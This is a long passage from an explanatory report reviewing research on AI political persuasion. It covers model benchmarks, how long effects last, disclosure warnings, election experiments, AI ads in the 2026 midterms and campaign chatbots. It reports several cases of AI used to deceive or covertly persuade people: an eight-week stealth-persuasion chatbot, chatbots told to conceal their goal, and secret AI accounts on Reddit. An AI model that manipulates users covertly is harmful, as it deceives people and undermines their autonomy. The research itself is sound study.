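The newest models in the "levers" study were from spring 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, most of them newer, on 19,145 Americans. The chatbots argued about either raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or college tuition for immigrants without legal status. The paper reports changes in the share of people who held a view, not points on a 0–100 scale.

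In the first experiment, in August 2025, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Earlier research by some of the same researchers had found no clear difference between Claude 3.5 and campaign videos, so newer models may well be more persuasive. But a seven-turn conversation also gives an AI far more time to argue than a video of 30 to 60 seconds.

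A second experiment in November used newer models from three of the four companies. These are the effects on views of the minimum wage:

| Company | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 14.1 | Gemini 3: 13.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 11.7 | GPT-5: 14.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 12.7 | Grok 4: 10.7 |

Claude did best on both issues in both experiments, and its lead over Grok on the minimum wage in November was unlikely to be due to chance. Differences between GPT and Gemini were small.

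The two columns are not directly comparable, because in November the chatbots always argued against the participant's own view, whether that meant arguing for or against the policy. But Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so it can serve as a rough baseline. Relative to Grok, Gemini gained 1.5 points between experiments, Claude gained 2.8 and GPT gained 4.8. The average gain is 3 points, with a rough 95% interval from −1 to 7, which is consistent with either steady improvement from one generation to the next or no improvement.

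Chen and colleagues also tested the fact-heavy instructions from the "levers" study, word for word in the first experiment, and found no overall benefit. In November, the instructions raised Claude's effect across both issues from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-5 with no advice on how to argue was the most persuasive combination. It was unusually likely to urge people to act, for example by signing a petition, and people in conversations with more of these appeals changed their minds more. The appeals may not have caused this, because a chatbot may suggest a petition only once someone is already being persuaded. Still, the GPT-5 result makes it risky to assume that future models will become more persuasive mainly by supplying more facts.

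The strongest evidence of recent progress comes from the later contest with debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an average effect of 13.9 points for newer models with fact-heavy instructions. The comparable average in the "levers" study was 10.6, though it included much weaker models. The later contest also used different issues and longer conversations, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the models. The new average is still below the 15.9 points that the best combinations achieved in 2025.

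### Is there a ceiling?

#### Reasons to expect one

Some limits on measured persuasion come from the scale, since someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points. In the last "levers" experiment, people averaged about 71.5 after talking to the AI, which had moved them by roughly 10.5 points. Without it they would have averaged about 61, so even an AI that moved everyone to 100 would have had an effect of only about 39 points. The 15.9-point effect is well short of that, so the scale alone doesn't explain why effects aren't larger.

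Settled opinions are probably a more important limit. A mediocre persuader can win over people who have barely thought about an issue, so a better one has to persuade people who have reasons for their view. Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories, including work by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, that people judge what others tell them too carefully to be persuaded of just anything. On these theories, a better argument helps only until the listener's own knowledge and interests become the main obstacle.

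Reading time also limits how many facts an AI can present. In the contest with debaters, the AI's replies averaged 294 words, and a typical conversation had six of them. Reading them at a normal speed of 240 words a minute takes more than seven minutes, or about half of the median conversation. If an AI tried to win by doubling the number of facts, people would have almost no time to think or reply.

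#### Reasons to doubt it

The limit on reading applies to one conversation, but someone who talks to an assistant every day could read hundreds of times as much over a year. None of these experiments tested that. Voice and video might also help a little.

The best reason to expect further gains is that models could be trained on the results of their own attempts to persuade. Reward modelling in the "levers" study could only select among replies a model had written under one set of instructions, so Hackenburg and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound. A model that learned from its own successes could develop approaches it would never have tried otherwise. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that reinforcement learning made even small models much more persuasive in simulated settings.

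Such training is difficult partly because a change of mind at the end of a conversation doesn't show which message caused it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, try to solve this by reading a simulated listener's beliefs after every turn and rewarding the persuader accordingly. The model gets far more feedback this way, but all of it comes from a simulation. Since AI still predicts individual people poorly, a model could become very good at persuading simulated listeners without becoming much better at persuading people. A company could avoid this problem by training on conversations with its own users.

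People have also repeatedly underestimated AI. Chen and colleagues point out that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, rose from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025. This is a good reason not to be confident about a ceiling on AI persuasion, but persuasion differs from mathematics because an argument's success depends on the person hearing it. The measured gains in persuasion have also been much smaller than those in mathematics, even though the same companies' models produced both.

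#### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would test old and new models on the same issues with the same kind of participants. So far, researchers have mostly compared results from different studies, so it is hard to tell whether a 3-point gain comes from a better model or from different questions. If models are near the limit of how persuasive they can be, the newest ones should persuade about equally well, even as their other abilities keep improving. Otherwise, each generation should beat the last by a similar margin.

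Researchers should also check which participants don't change their views at all. Suppose 40% don't after talking to a 2024 model. If a much better model leaves the same 40% unmoved and only shifts the others further, that would suggest some people resist persuasion however good the model is. If the unmoved share falls to 30% and then 20% as models improve, including on issues people care about deeply, the earlier models were probably just not persuasive enough.

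Someone could also repeat the reward-modelling experiment with a current model and vary the amount of training data. If ten times as many real conversations raise persuasion by only a fraction of a point when the model talks to new people, training on the results of conversations is unlikely to produce the large increase that many warnings depend on. A steady gain with each increase in data would be more worrying, especially if the share of false claims rose too. The test would create a more persuasive AI, so whoever ran it would have good reason to keep the model private.

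## Whether the effects last and occur outside paid experiments

Almost all the effects described so far were measured in people whom researchers recruited for a conversation and surveyed minutes later. Outside experiments, people mostly use chatbots for other tasks and don't have to sit through an argument. In a field experiment released in November 2026, Kalla and colleagues tested hidden persuasion during ordinary chatbot use and found almost no effect. Open persuasion still works well on people who agree to talk, but most of its effect fades within months.

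### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Kalla and colleagues randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot built for stealth persuasion. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally in ordinary use, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view of it without announcing that it was doing so. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the AI argued openly.

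| Treatment | Effect in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The overt conversation was about as persuasive as the chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested on college tuition in August 2025, so these participants don't seem to have been unusually stubborn. The conversation also came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade. But even if 60% of that effect had faded, roughly what other researchers have found after a month, it would still have been about four times as large as the stealth effect.

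The stealth effect could be small because hidden arguments are weak or because users rarely encountered them, since the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. If every user raised the policy, the hidden arguments were less than a tenth as effective as one open conversation. If only about 9% of users ever raised it, the hidden arguments could have been just as effective on those people as an open conversation:

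0.36 × 0.094 ≈ 0.034

Under either explanation, stealth persuasion would do little to shift public opinion on this one policy. But the explanations have different implications for subjects that people discuss with chatbots every day, such as their health or their job. If the arguments were rare, stealth persuasion could work much better on those subjects. A chatbot could also raise a subject unprompted, but users would then be more likely to notice that it was trying to persuade them.

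Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk AI poses to democracies. Their results support this for chatbots that argue about politics. Still, a shift of 1 percentage point would be similar to the effect of the average presidential advertisement, which moved voting intentions by 0.7 points in Coppock and colleagues' experiments. A 1-point shift that held up among 50 million users would change about 500,000 opinions.

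### Getting people into the conversation

A campaign that wants the larger effect has to persuade people to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues describe this problem using a theory by the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must first "receive" a message and can only then "accept" it. Most experiments measure acceptance among people who are certain to receive the message. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of both steps with a calculation that amounts to this:

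cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their view

The researchers set the share at 5%, roughly the increase in support for the tuition policy that remained five weeks after a conversation with Claude. To find the cost of a conversation, they bought advertisements from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and compared the cost with that of recruiting people on Prolific.

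| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The published version gives a range of $48 to $75, the figures Simon quotes. Running the chatbot accounted for only about 5 cents per conversation.

The $100 figure for traditional campaigning is an estimate for YouTube video ads. In the survey experiment, the teacher's video had the same lasting effect as the chatbot, about 5 percentage points. But participants had to watch it and were told to pay attention, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of such an effect would remain in real life. The median guess was 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest guess, 1%, because real campaigns usually have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate them.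 That leaves one persuaded voter per 2,000 views, which cost $100 at $50 per thousand views.

They did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all, and the chatbot looks cheaper largely because of this difference. With the experts' median guess, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot estimates. If the chatbot lost half of its effect outside the experiment, it would cost between $96 and $147 per persuaded voter. A loss that large is plausible, because Chen and colleagues read the conversations and found that people recruited on Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta.

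Newer models should reduce the cost. The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' 2026 study raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with about 13 in the earlier study. If the same share of the effect lasted, each persuaded voter would cost about a third less. But a "persuaded voter" here is someone who now supports a tuition policy and may still vote as before.

Finding enough people to talk to the chatbot is a bigger obstacle than price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73, fewer than 1 in 100, sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and persuade 57,000 voters. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking to all of them would persuade 5,500.

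Researchers who have found large effects also accept that reaching people is difficult. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, who co-wrote the "levers" study, calls getting people to engage with a chatbot at all a high bar. After their contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues noted that conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes are hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to have them. They also point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is, so reach can matter more.

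Some people do seek out arguments. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and ask others to change it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. Users award deltas to comments that changed or seriously challenged their view. The researchers' paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites experts' fears that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion, but their own experiment deceived people who had not agreed to take part.

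The deltas are evidence that AI can persuade people who are not being paid and don't know they are in an experiment. But a delta may mean only that someone found an argument challenging. Users of this forum have also asked to hear the other side, so they are much more receptive than strangers texted by a campaign would be.

### Warnings and labels

People may be harder to persuade if they know who is trying to persuade them and why. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Just before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such a notice makes any difference. 1,500 UK adults each talked to the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. Some saw no notice, some saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and others saw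 the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

| What participants saw | Average change in attitude (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing one. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' earlier tuition experiment, Claude was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI, both immediately and five weeks later.

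Everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. Opinions still changed a lot, so a vague awareness that someone has an agenda may not be enough to protect people. Those who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. But they learned the chatbot's goal, its method and its orders to conceal the goal all at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

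This kind of disclosure is of limited use against a covert operation, which would not publish its instructions, but a general warning doesn't depend on the persuader's honesty. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were told that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling people which way the AI would argue made no detectable difference.

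The benefit was more modest when Orchinik and Rand combined the results on the 0–100 scale instead of as percentages, with the warnings reducing the change by about 2 points. Average changes differed widely between topics, and where the change was small, even halving it made little difference in points. Participants' general trust in generative AI did not fall detectably, so the warnings seem to have made people more careful in these conversations without putting them off AI altogether.

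#### Warnings can also protect false beliefs

Political attacks on an AI company could have a similar effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of this message also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

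This message reduced persuasion by 28% and cut the share of participants who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who saw it wrote and argued more, so they weren't simply ignoring the AI. A milder version, without the material about Altman, reduced persuasion by 23%.

ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful in these conversations, so the message made people more resistant to what most economists would consider a correction. Whether that resistance is good depends on what the AI is telling people. It is accurate to warn that AI can be selective, but politicians could also accuse it of political bias to keep supporters from hearing inconvenient facts.

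Warnings don't always help. Costello and colleagues warned believers in conspiracy theories and found no detectable effect, although their interval, from making the AI 6.1 points less persuasive to 2.5 points more, only just includes a halving of the AI's effect. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political questions, which usually have reasonable arguments on both sides. In another experiment, people used writing assistants that favoured one side of an issue, and warning them before or after the task did not reduce the change in their views, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*.

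All these experiments tested warnings that people had just read. Someone who sees the same warning every time they open an app may stop noticing it, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge. Their participants also had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot. A real user who learned of its instructions could close the window, so disclosure might reduce persuasion by more than half outside an experiment.

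### How long the effects last

In the "levers" study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), Rand said that around half of the effect remained in Britain and about a third in the US. The US experiment had moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris, so a third of that would be a little over 1 point. Rand also noted that social scientists rarely find any effect after a month.

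The longest follow-up is to the contest with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone who had talked with the AI or human persuaders. Of those in the three policy experiments, 2,782 answered the same attitude questions again, a median of ten months after their conversation.

| Persuader | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
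|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in the "levers" study | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Claude in Chen and colleagues' tuition experiment | 5 weeks | 57% |
| The teacher's video in the same experiment | 5 weeks | 56% |
| AI in the contest | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Humans in the contest | 5–10 months | 5% |

These shares depend partly on how researchers measure opinion. The 57% comes from the average of three questions about benefits for immigrants. On the tuition question alone, support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still up by about 5 after five weeks, so only about 38% of the effect remained.

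In the contest, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is compatible with no effect and left AI only 1.5 points ahead. If attitudes have a standard deviation of about 25 points, AI's remaining effect was 0.08 standard deviations, about the same as the effect Kalla and Broockman's canvassers had on immigration attitudes three to six months after a doorstep conversation. The canvassers' immediate effect was probably much smaller than the AI's, so a larger share of it may have lasted, but the topics and participants differed too much to be sure.

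The effect on donations did not last either. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and asked how much they wanted to donate. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. Claude's success with a single gift is therefore weak evidence that it could persuade people to give every month.

Still, it is surprising that AI's effect on attitudes was detectable after ten months. People who had agreed with the AI only out of politeness would have had little reason to keep doing so in a survey that much later, so some of the original change was probably genuine. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that AI's effect faded faster than a human's, which they had thought possible because AI's long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections.

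The effect also seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of it disappeared every month, about 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. But 14% remained, which suggests that a few people changed their minds for good or that many kept a small part of the change, although this comparison is across different models and issues.

Attitude scores may not capture all of the lasting effects. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The AI made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. This may be partly because people who already feel certain have little room to become more so. It may also be easier for an AI to make an opponent hesitate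 than to turn a mild supporter into a committed one.

Timing matters to a campaign because the effects fade. A conversation in the last week before a vote could keep most of its effect until polling day, while one held the previous winter would have very little left. A campaign could also try to talk to the same people again.

### Whether repeated conversations add up

Many people use chatbots every day, so the effect of one conversation may not predict the effect of a year of them well. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers should test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and feel they have a relationship.

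A simple model shows why the answer matters so much. Suppose each conversation moves someone by the same number of points, e, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many conversations, the effect approaches:

total effect = e ÷ (1 − r)

If each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the effect survives a month, monthly conversations would level off at about 17 points. Weekly conversations would level off at about 49, enough to move many people to the other side of an issue. These estimates rest on the assumptions that the effect fades steadily, which is too simple, and that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is more doubtful. By the tenth, the AI may have used its best arguments, and anyone they could persuade may already agree.

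Some evidence suggests that AI's persuasive advantage shrinks with repeated exposure. In the quiz experiment that set Claude against paid human persuaders, Claude's lead shrank as the quiz went on, apparently because people learned to distrust it. An honest AI, or one whose deception was harder to detect, might not have this problem.

Researchers have begun to study longer periods. *Talk2AI* (2026) collects conversations with 770 Italian adults, each of whom discussed one subject with one AI model once a week for four weeks. The subjects were climate change, math anxiety and health misinformation. Researchers can use these records to see whether later conversations still change people's minds or just repeat earlier ones.

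Kalla and colleagues ran their experiment for twice as long, but they repeated only the hidden persuasion and held the open conversation once. Their result is therefore evidence that occasional hidden arguments don't build up into a large effect, but it doesn't show what eight weeks of open argument would do. A campaign would also struggle to find people willing to go through that, since few of those who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement had even one short conversation for a dollar.

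## What has happened in elections and covert influence campaigns

Most of the experiments described so far concerned policies that participants had barely thought about. Elections are a harder test because voters usually know the candidates and hear from both sides for months. Researchers have tried persuasive chatbots on voters before three national elections, and some people changed how they said they would vote. Campaigns and foreign governments have since used AI too, most visibly in the US midterms of November 2026. Nobody has shown that this changed an election result, although the data are too crude to rule out a small effect.

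### Experiments before three national elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). The 2,306 American participants first rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Each then chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why in writing. A chatbot given these answers argued for one of the candidates over three rounds of messages.

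These experiments had no neutral control group. The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one candidate or the other, so the table shows the gap between two groups that chatbots had pushed in opposite directions. On average, each chatbot accounts for about half of that gap.

| Election | Gap in candidate preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
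|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

The US gap is probably smaller because almost every American already had a firm opinion of Trump. A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot arguing for legalisation ended up 14.8 points more supportive than strong opponents in a control group. When the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts, the gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

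Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the paper, that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale" from political advertising. That seems too strong for the US presidential race. Half of the US gap is about 1.5 points, while the average advertisement in Coppock and colleagues' experiments moved opinion of a candidate by a little over 1 point. The comparison is rough because the two studies' questions differed, but the chatbot also had several minutes of a voter's attention. The Canadian and Polish results support the claim better.

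The US chatbots also raised the stated likelihood of voting by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale among supporters of the candidate they promoted. Most of this gain came from people who weren't already certain to vote. The chatbots had no detectable effect on whether the other candidate's supporters planned to vote.

#### How many people changed their vote

David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told the news agency AFP that about 1 in 25 Americans in the study changed their answer when asked how they would vote that day, according to Vanguard. In Canada and Poland, about 1 in 10 did. Rand added that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes.

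The net changes in the US were smaller. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points, or about 1 person in 48, among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. A count of everyone who changed their answer could include people who moved away from the chatbot's candidate, which may explain the difference.

The claim that a third of the effect lasted is also less certain than it sounds. Lin and colleagues surveyed the Americans again more than a month later and calculated how well each person's immediate change predicted their later one. The result for candidate preference was 0.34, which they interpreted as about a third of the effect persisting. But this figure could be well above zero even if the chatbots had done nothing, because people's answers vary a little each time and two earlier ratings predict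 a later rating better than one does.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. In that comparison, about 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, which is less than 1 point and could be due to chance. A larger share of the effect on stated votes for Harris remained, with a gap of 3.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 5.5), but the gap in stated votes for Trump disappeared.

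#### Doubts about the experiments

The journal's referees raised other doubts in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One pointed out that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and that the researchers hadn't measured any real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. Another asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of the scale, since a supporter can move from 100 to 98 and still be committed.

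The American participants may not have known that the AI would try to persuade them. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers told them beforehand that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental", and the supplement mentions the AI's instructions to persuade only in the debriefing. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press summary, states instead that participants were aware the AI would try to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand found that warnings can roughly halve political persuasion, so the effect might have been smaller if participants had known.

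In all three countries, the chatbots for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Rand attributes this to models copying patterns in their training data, where he says right-leaning content tends to be less accurate. The accuracy scores are imperfect, however. The AI that checked the claims gave 0 out of 100 to a paragraph praising Harris's transparency, partly because it was one-sided, though a one-sided paragraph can still be accurate.

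### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Groups and candidates spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, according to estimates in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan, inside a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians in bronze armour. Another showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both candidates won, and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* calls the overall result a Democratic landslide.

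The estimate comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. It found 33 AI advertisements by May, 164 by early September and close to 300 by the last weekend of the campaign. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the group looks for disclaimers, news reports and images its staff recognise as AI-made. The group calls its totals an undercount because many uses of AI leave no visible trace. In the September count, 69% of the advertisements had no disclaimer.

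This method is more likely to find advertisements that are conspicuous or controversial. If a campaign used AI to write a better script for an ordinary commercial, or to choose among 50 versions of it, the list would probably not include it. The list may therefore understate how useful AI is to campaigns.

Even $187 million is a small part of political ad spending. Digiday's *Media Buying Briefing* cites AdImpact, a tracking firm, which estimates that spending for the 2025–26 cycle totaled $12.06 billion. The known AI advertisements account for about 1.6% of that. Wesleyan Media Project's own *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) gives a lower total of just over $7 billion, which raises the share to about 2.7%.

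Strategists in both parties told KPBS the advertisements had made little impression. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, thought many were too absurd to work and said effective advertisements are often true stories told by real people. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican, couldn't recall a memorable one but expected AI advertisements to be indistinguishable from ordinary ones by 2028. A Dallas programmer remembered thinking they were obviously fake but had forgotten their content. These are only impressions, and an advertisement can be memorable without changing anyone's vote.

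### Did AI fail because the side that used it lost?

Tadepalli treats the result as evidence that AI persuasion doesn't work outside the laboratory. Republicans did most of the AI advertising, yet they didn't beat their polls, which underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. The election result alone would show very little, but comparing it with the polls improves the argument, because polls should already reflect an unpopular president or a weak candidate.

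The political climate was bad for Republicans before most of the advertisements ran. In August, the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* described low presidential approval and public worry about the cost of living. A party in that position could run effective advertisements and still lose. Campaigns that are behind may also be more willing to try something cheap and outrageous, so being behind may lead campaigns to use AI advertisements rather than result from them.

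If AI failed because the side that spent more on it lost, then by the same reasoning nearly all political advertising failed, including television. Republican candidates spent $5.51 billion on advertisements of every kind, compared with the Democrats' $5.11 billion, according to Digiday. But national totals can hide big local differences. The Wesleyan Media Project found that 93% of the advertising money in Georgia's Senate race between 12 and 25 October supported the Democrats, so a fair comparison would have to account for who else was advertising in each race.

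A win by a candidate backed by AI advertisements is also weak evidence that the advertisements persuaded voters. In the Texas Republican primary, an advertisement supporting Ken Paxton used AI to show the incumbent senator, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton won the primary, then lost to Talarico in November after more AI advertisements. Someone who looked only at the primary could have concluded that the advertisements worked.

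The polling error is also a flawed measure of persuasion. It could come from misjudging who would turn out rather than from persuasion. Polls already reflect the effect of advertisements that ran before them, so only persuasion after the last poll would add to the error. The effect might also be too small to detect. If AI advertisements worked as well as the average presidential advertisement in Coppock and colleagues' study, they would move the votes of those who saw them by about 0.7 percentage points, which a polling error of four points would easily hide.

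The midterms therefore make it unlikely that these advertisements had an enormous effect, but don't show whether AI advertisements work better or worse than ordinary ones. A campaign could find out by showing an AI version of an advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and an ordinary version in others, then surveying voters in both.

These cases are also poor evidence about how persuasive chatbots are. In the laboratory, AI persuades mainly by answering people's objections with a lot of relevant information, which a video of a Trojan horse doesn't do. AI made the video cheaper to produce, but it would probably have had much the same effect if human animators had made it.

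### Chatbots that text voters

A few campaigns have had chatbots converse with voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, used a chatbot to text voters. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs such chatbots for campaigns, reported 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts, or about 1.2%.

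The systems work roughly like this:

1. The campaign supplies speeches, press releases and other approved material, and the chatbot answers only from that.
2. The chatbot texts a voter, who can reply, ignore it or opt out.
3. In Vector's version, a second AI checks each answer for mistakes before it goes out.
4. As the conversation develops, software from a company called Convos.ai scores the voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to help the campaign).
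5. The campaign receives the score and the full conversation, and decides whom to contact again.

#### A rough estimate of the votes

None of these campaigns has published a measurement of how many votes its chatbot won, but the US experiment allows a guess for Parsi's:

votes = conversations × share who change their vote × share of changes that last

400 × 1/25 × 1/3 ≈ 5

This estimate depends on several assumptions:

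- A text conversation with a real voter is as persuasive as a paid conversation in an experiment.
- Voters who reply are no more or less open to persuasion than the experiment's participants.
- Every switch in the experiment was caused by the chatbot and went its way.
- A third of the switches last until the election.
- People who say they will switch actually vote that way.
- A little-known candidate for Congress gains as much from a conversation as Harris or Trump did.
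- The texts have no effect on the other 22,600 people, including those they annoy.

Some of these choices probably make the estimate too high and others too low. Someone who switches their vote the day before an election has little time to switch back, and voters may be easier to persuade when they know less about the candidates. The next table shows how much the estimate depends on these choices.

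| Assumptions | Parsi's campaign | All of Vector's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% switch (the net US figure for Harris), a quarter of it lasts | 2 votes | about 180 |
| 1 in 25 switch, a third of it lasts | 5 votes | about 470 |
| 1 in 10 switch (as in Canada and Poland), all of it lasts | 40 votes | 3,500 |

Under the middle assumptions, Parsi's campaign would win one vote for about every 4,300 texts, or about 116 votes from texting 500,000 people. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate for traditional contact late in a general election was one vote per 800 people contacted. A text is much cheaper than a visit, so the chatbot could still be good value, but it would not transform a campaign.

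The low response rate shows that the chatbots reached few people, but it doesn't measure how well they persuaded those they reached. Tadepalli nonetheless concludes from it that the chatbots didn't work. Marty Santalucia of Vector told CBS News that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, far longer than the median of about six minutes in the US experiment. But an hour of texting can include long gaps, and Santalucia's firm sells the service.

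Vector trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, a listening method that did worst among the eight sets of instructions tested in Hackenburg and colleagues' "levers" study. It may work better for Vector because it encourages people to keep talking and reveals what they care about. One voter told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism, something she said she had never shared with anyone. A campaign could use such information to decide what its human volunteers should say, so a chatbot might help it win votes without persuading anyone itself. Parsi personally phoned many of the voters whom the chatbot had scored as strongly opposed.

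Few voters went to chatbots for election information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults reported doing so for the 2026 election. It also describes research on conversations with ChatGPT and Grok, in which people asked about political facts, such as when an election was, much more often than they asked for a judgment, such as whom to vote for.

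### Foreign influence operations

Foreign governments can use tactics that would embarrass a political campaign, such as fake people and invented news, but they have the same trouble finding an audience. According to CNA, US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others tried to influence the midterms, apparently with minimal results. Officials had expected their activity to surge around election day, but it didn't.

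CNA also summarised recent findings by companies that track such campaigns:

- Graphika, which analyses social networks, studied three groups of accounts on X linked to China. Most of the attention they received came from within their own circles.
- Alethea, a threat intelligence firm, reported on Doppelgänger, a long-running operation backed by the Russian state. In early October it was targeting elections in the US, Israel and France at once, with more than 50 fake accounts, over 150,000 posts and more than 1,000 bots to boost them.
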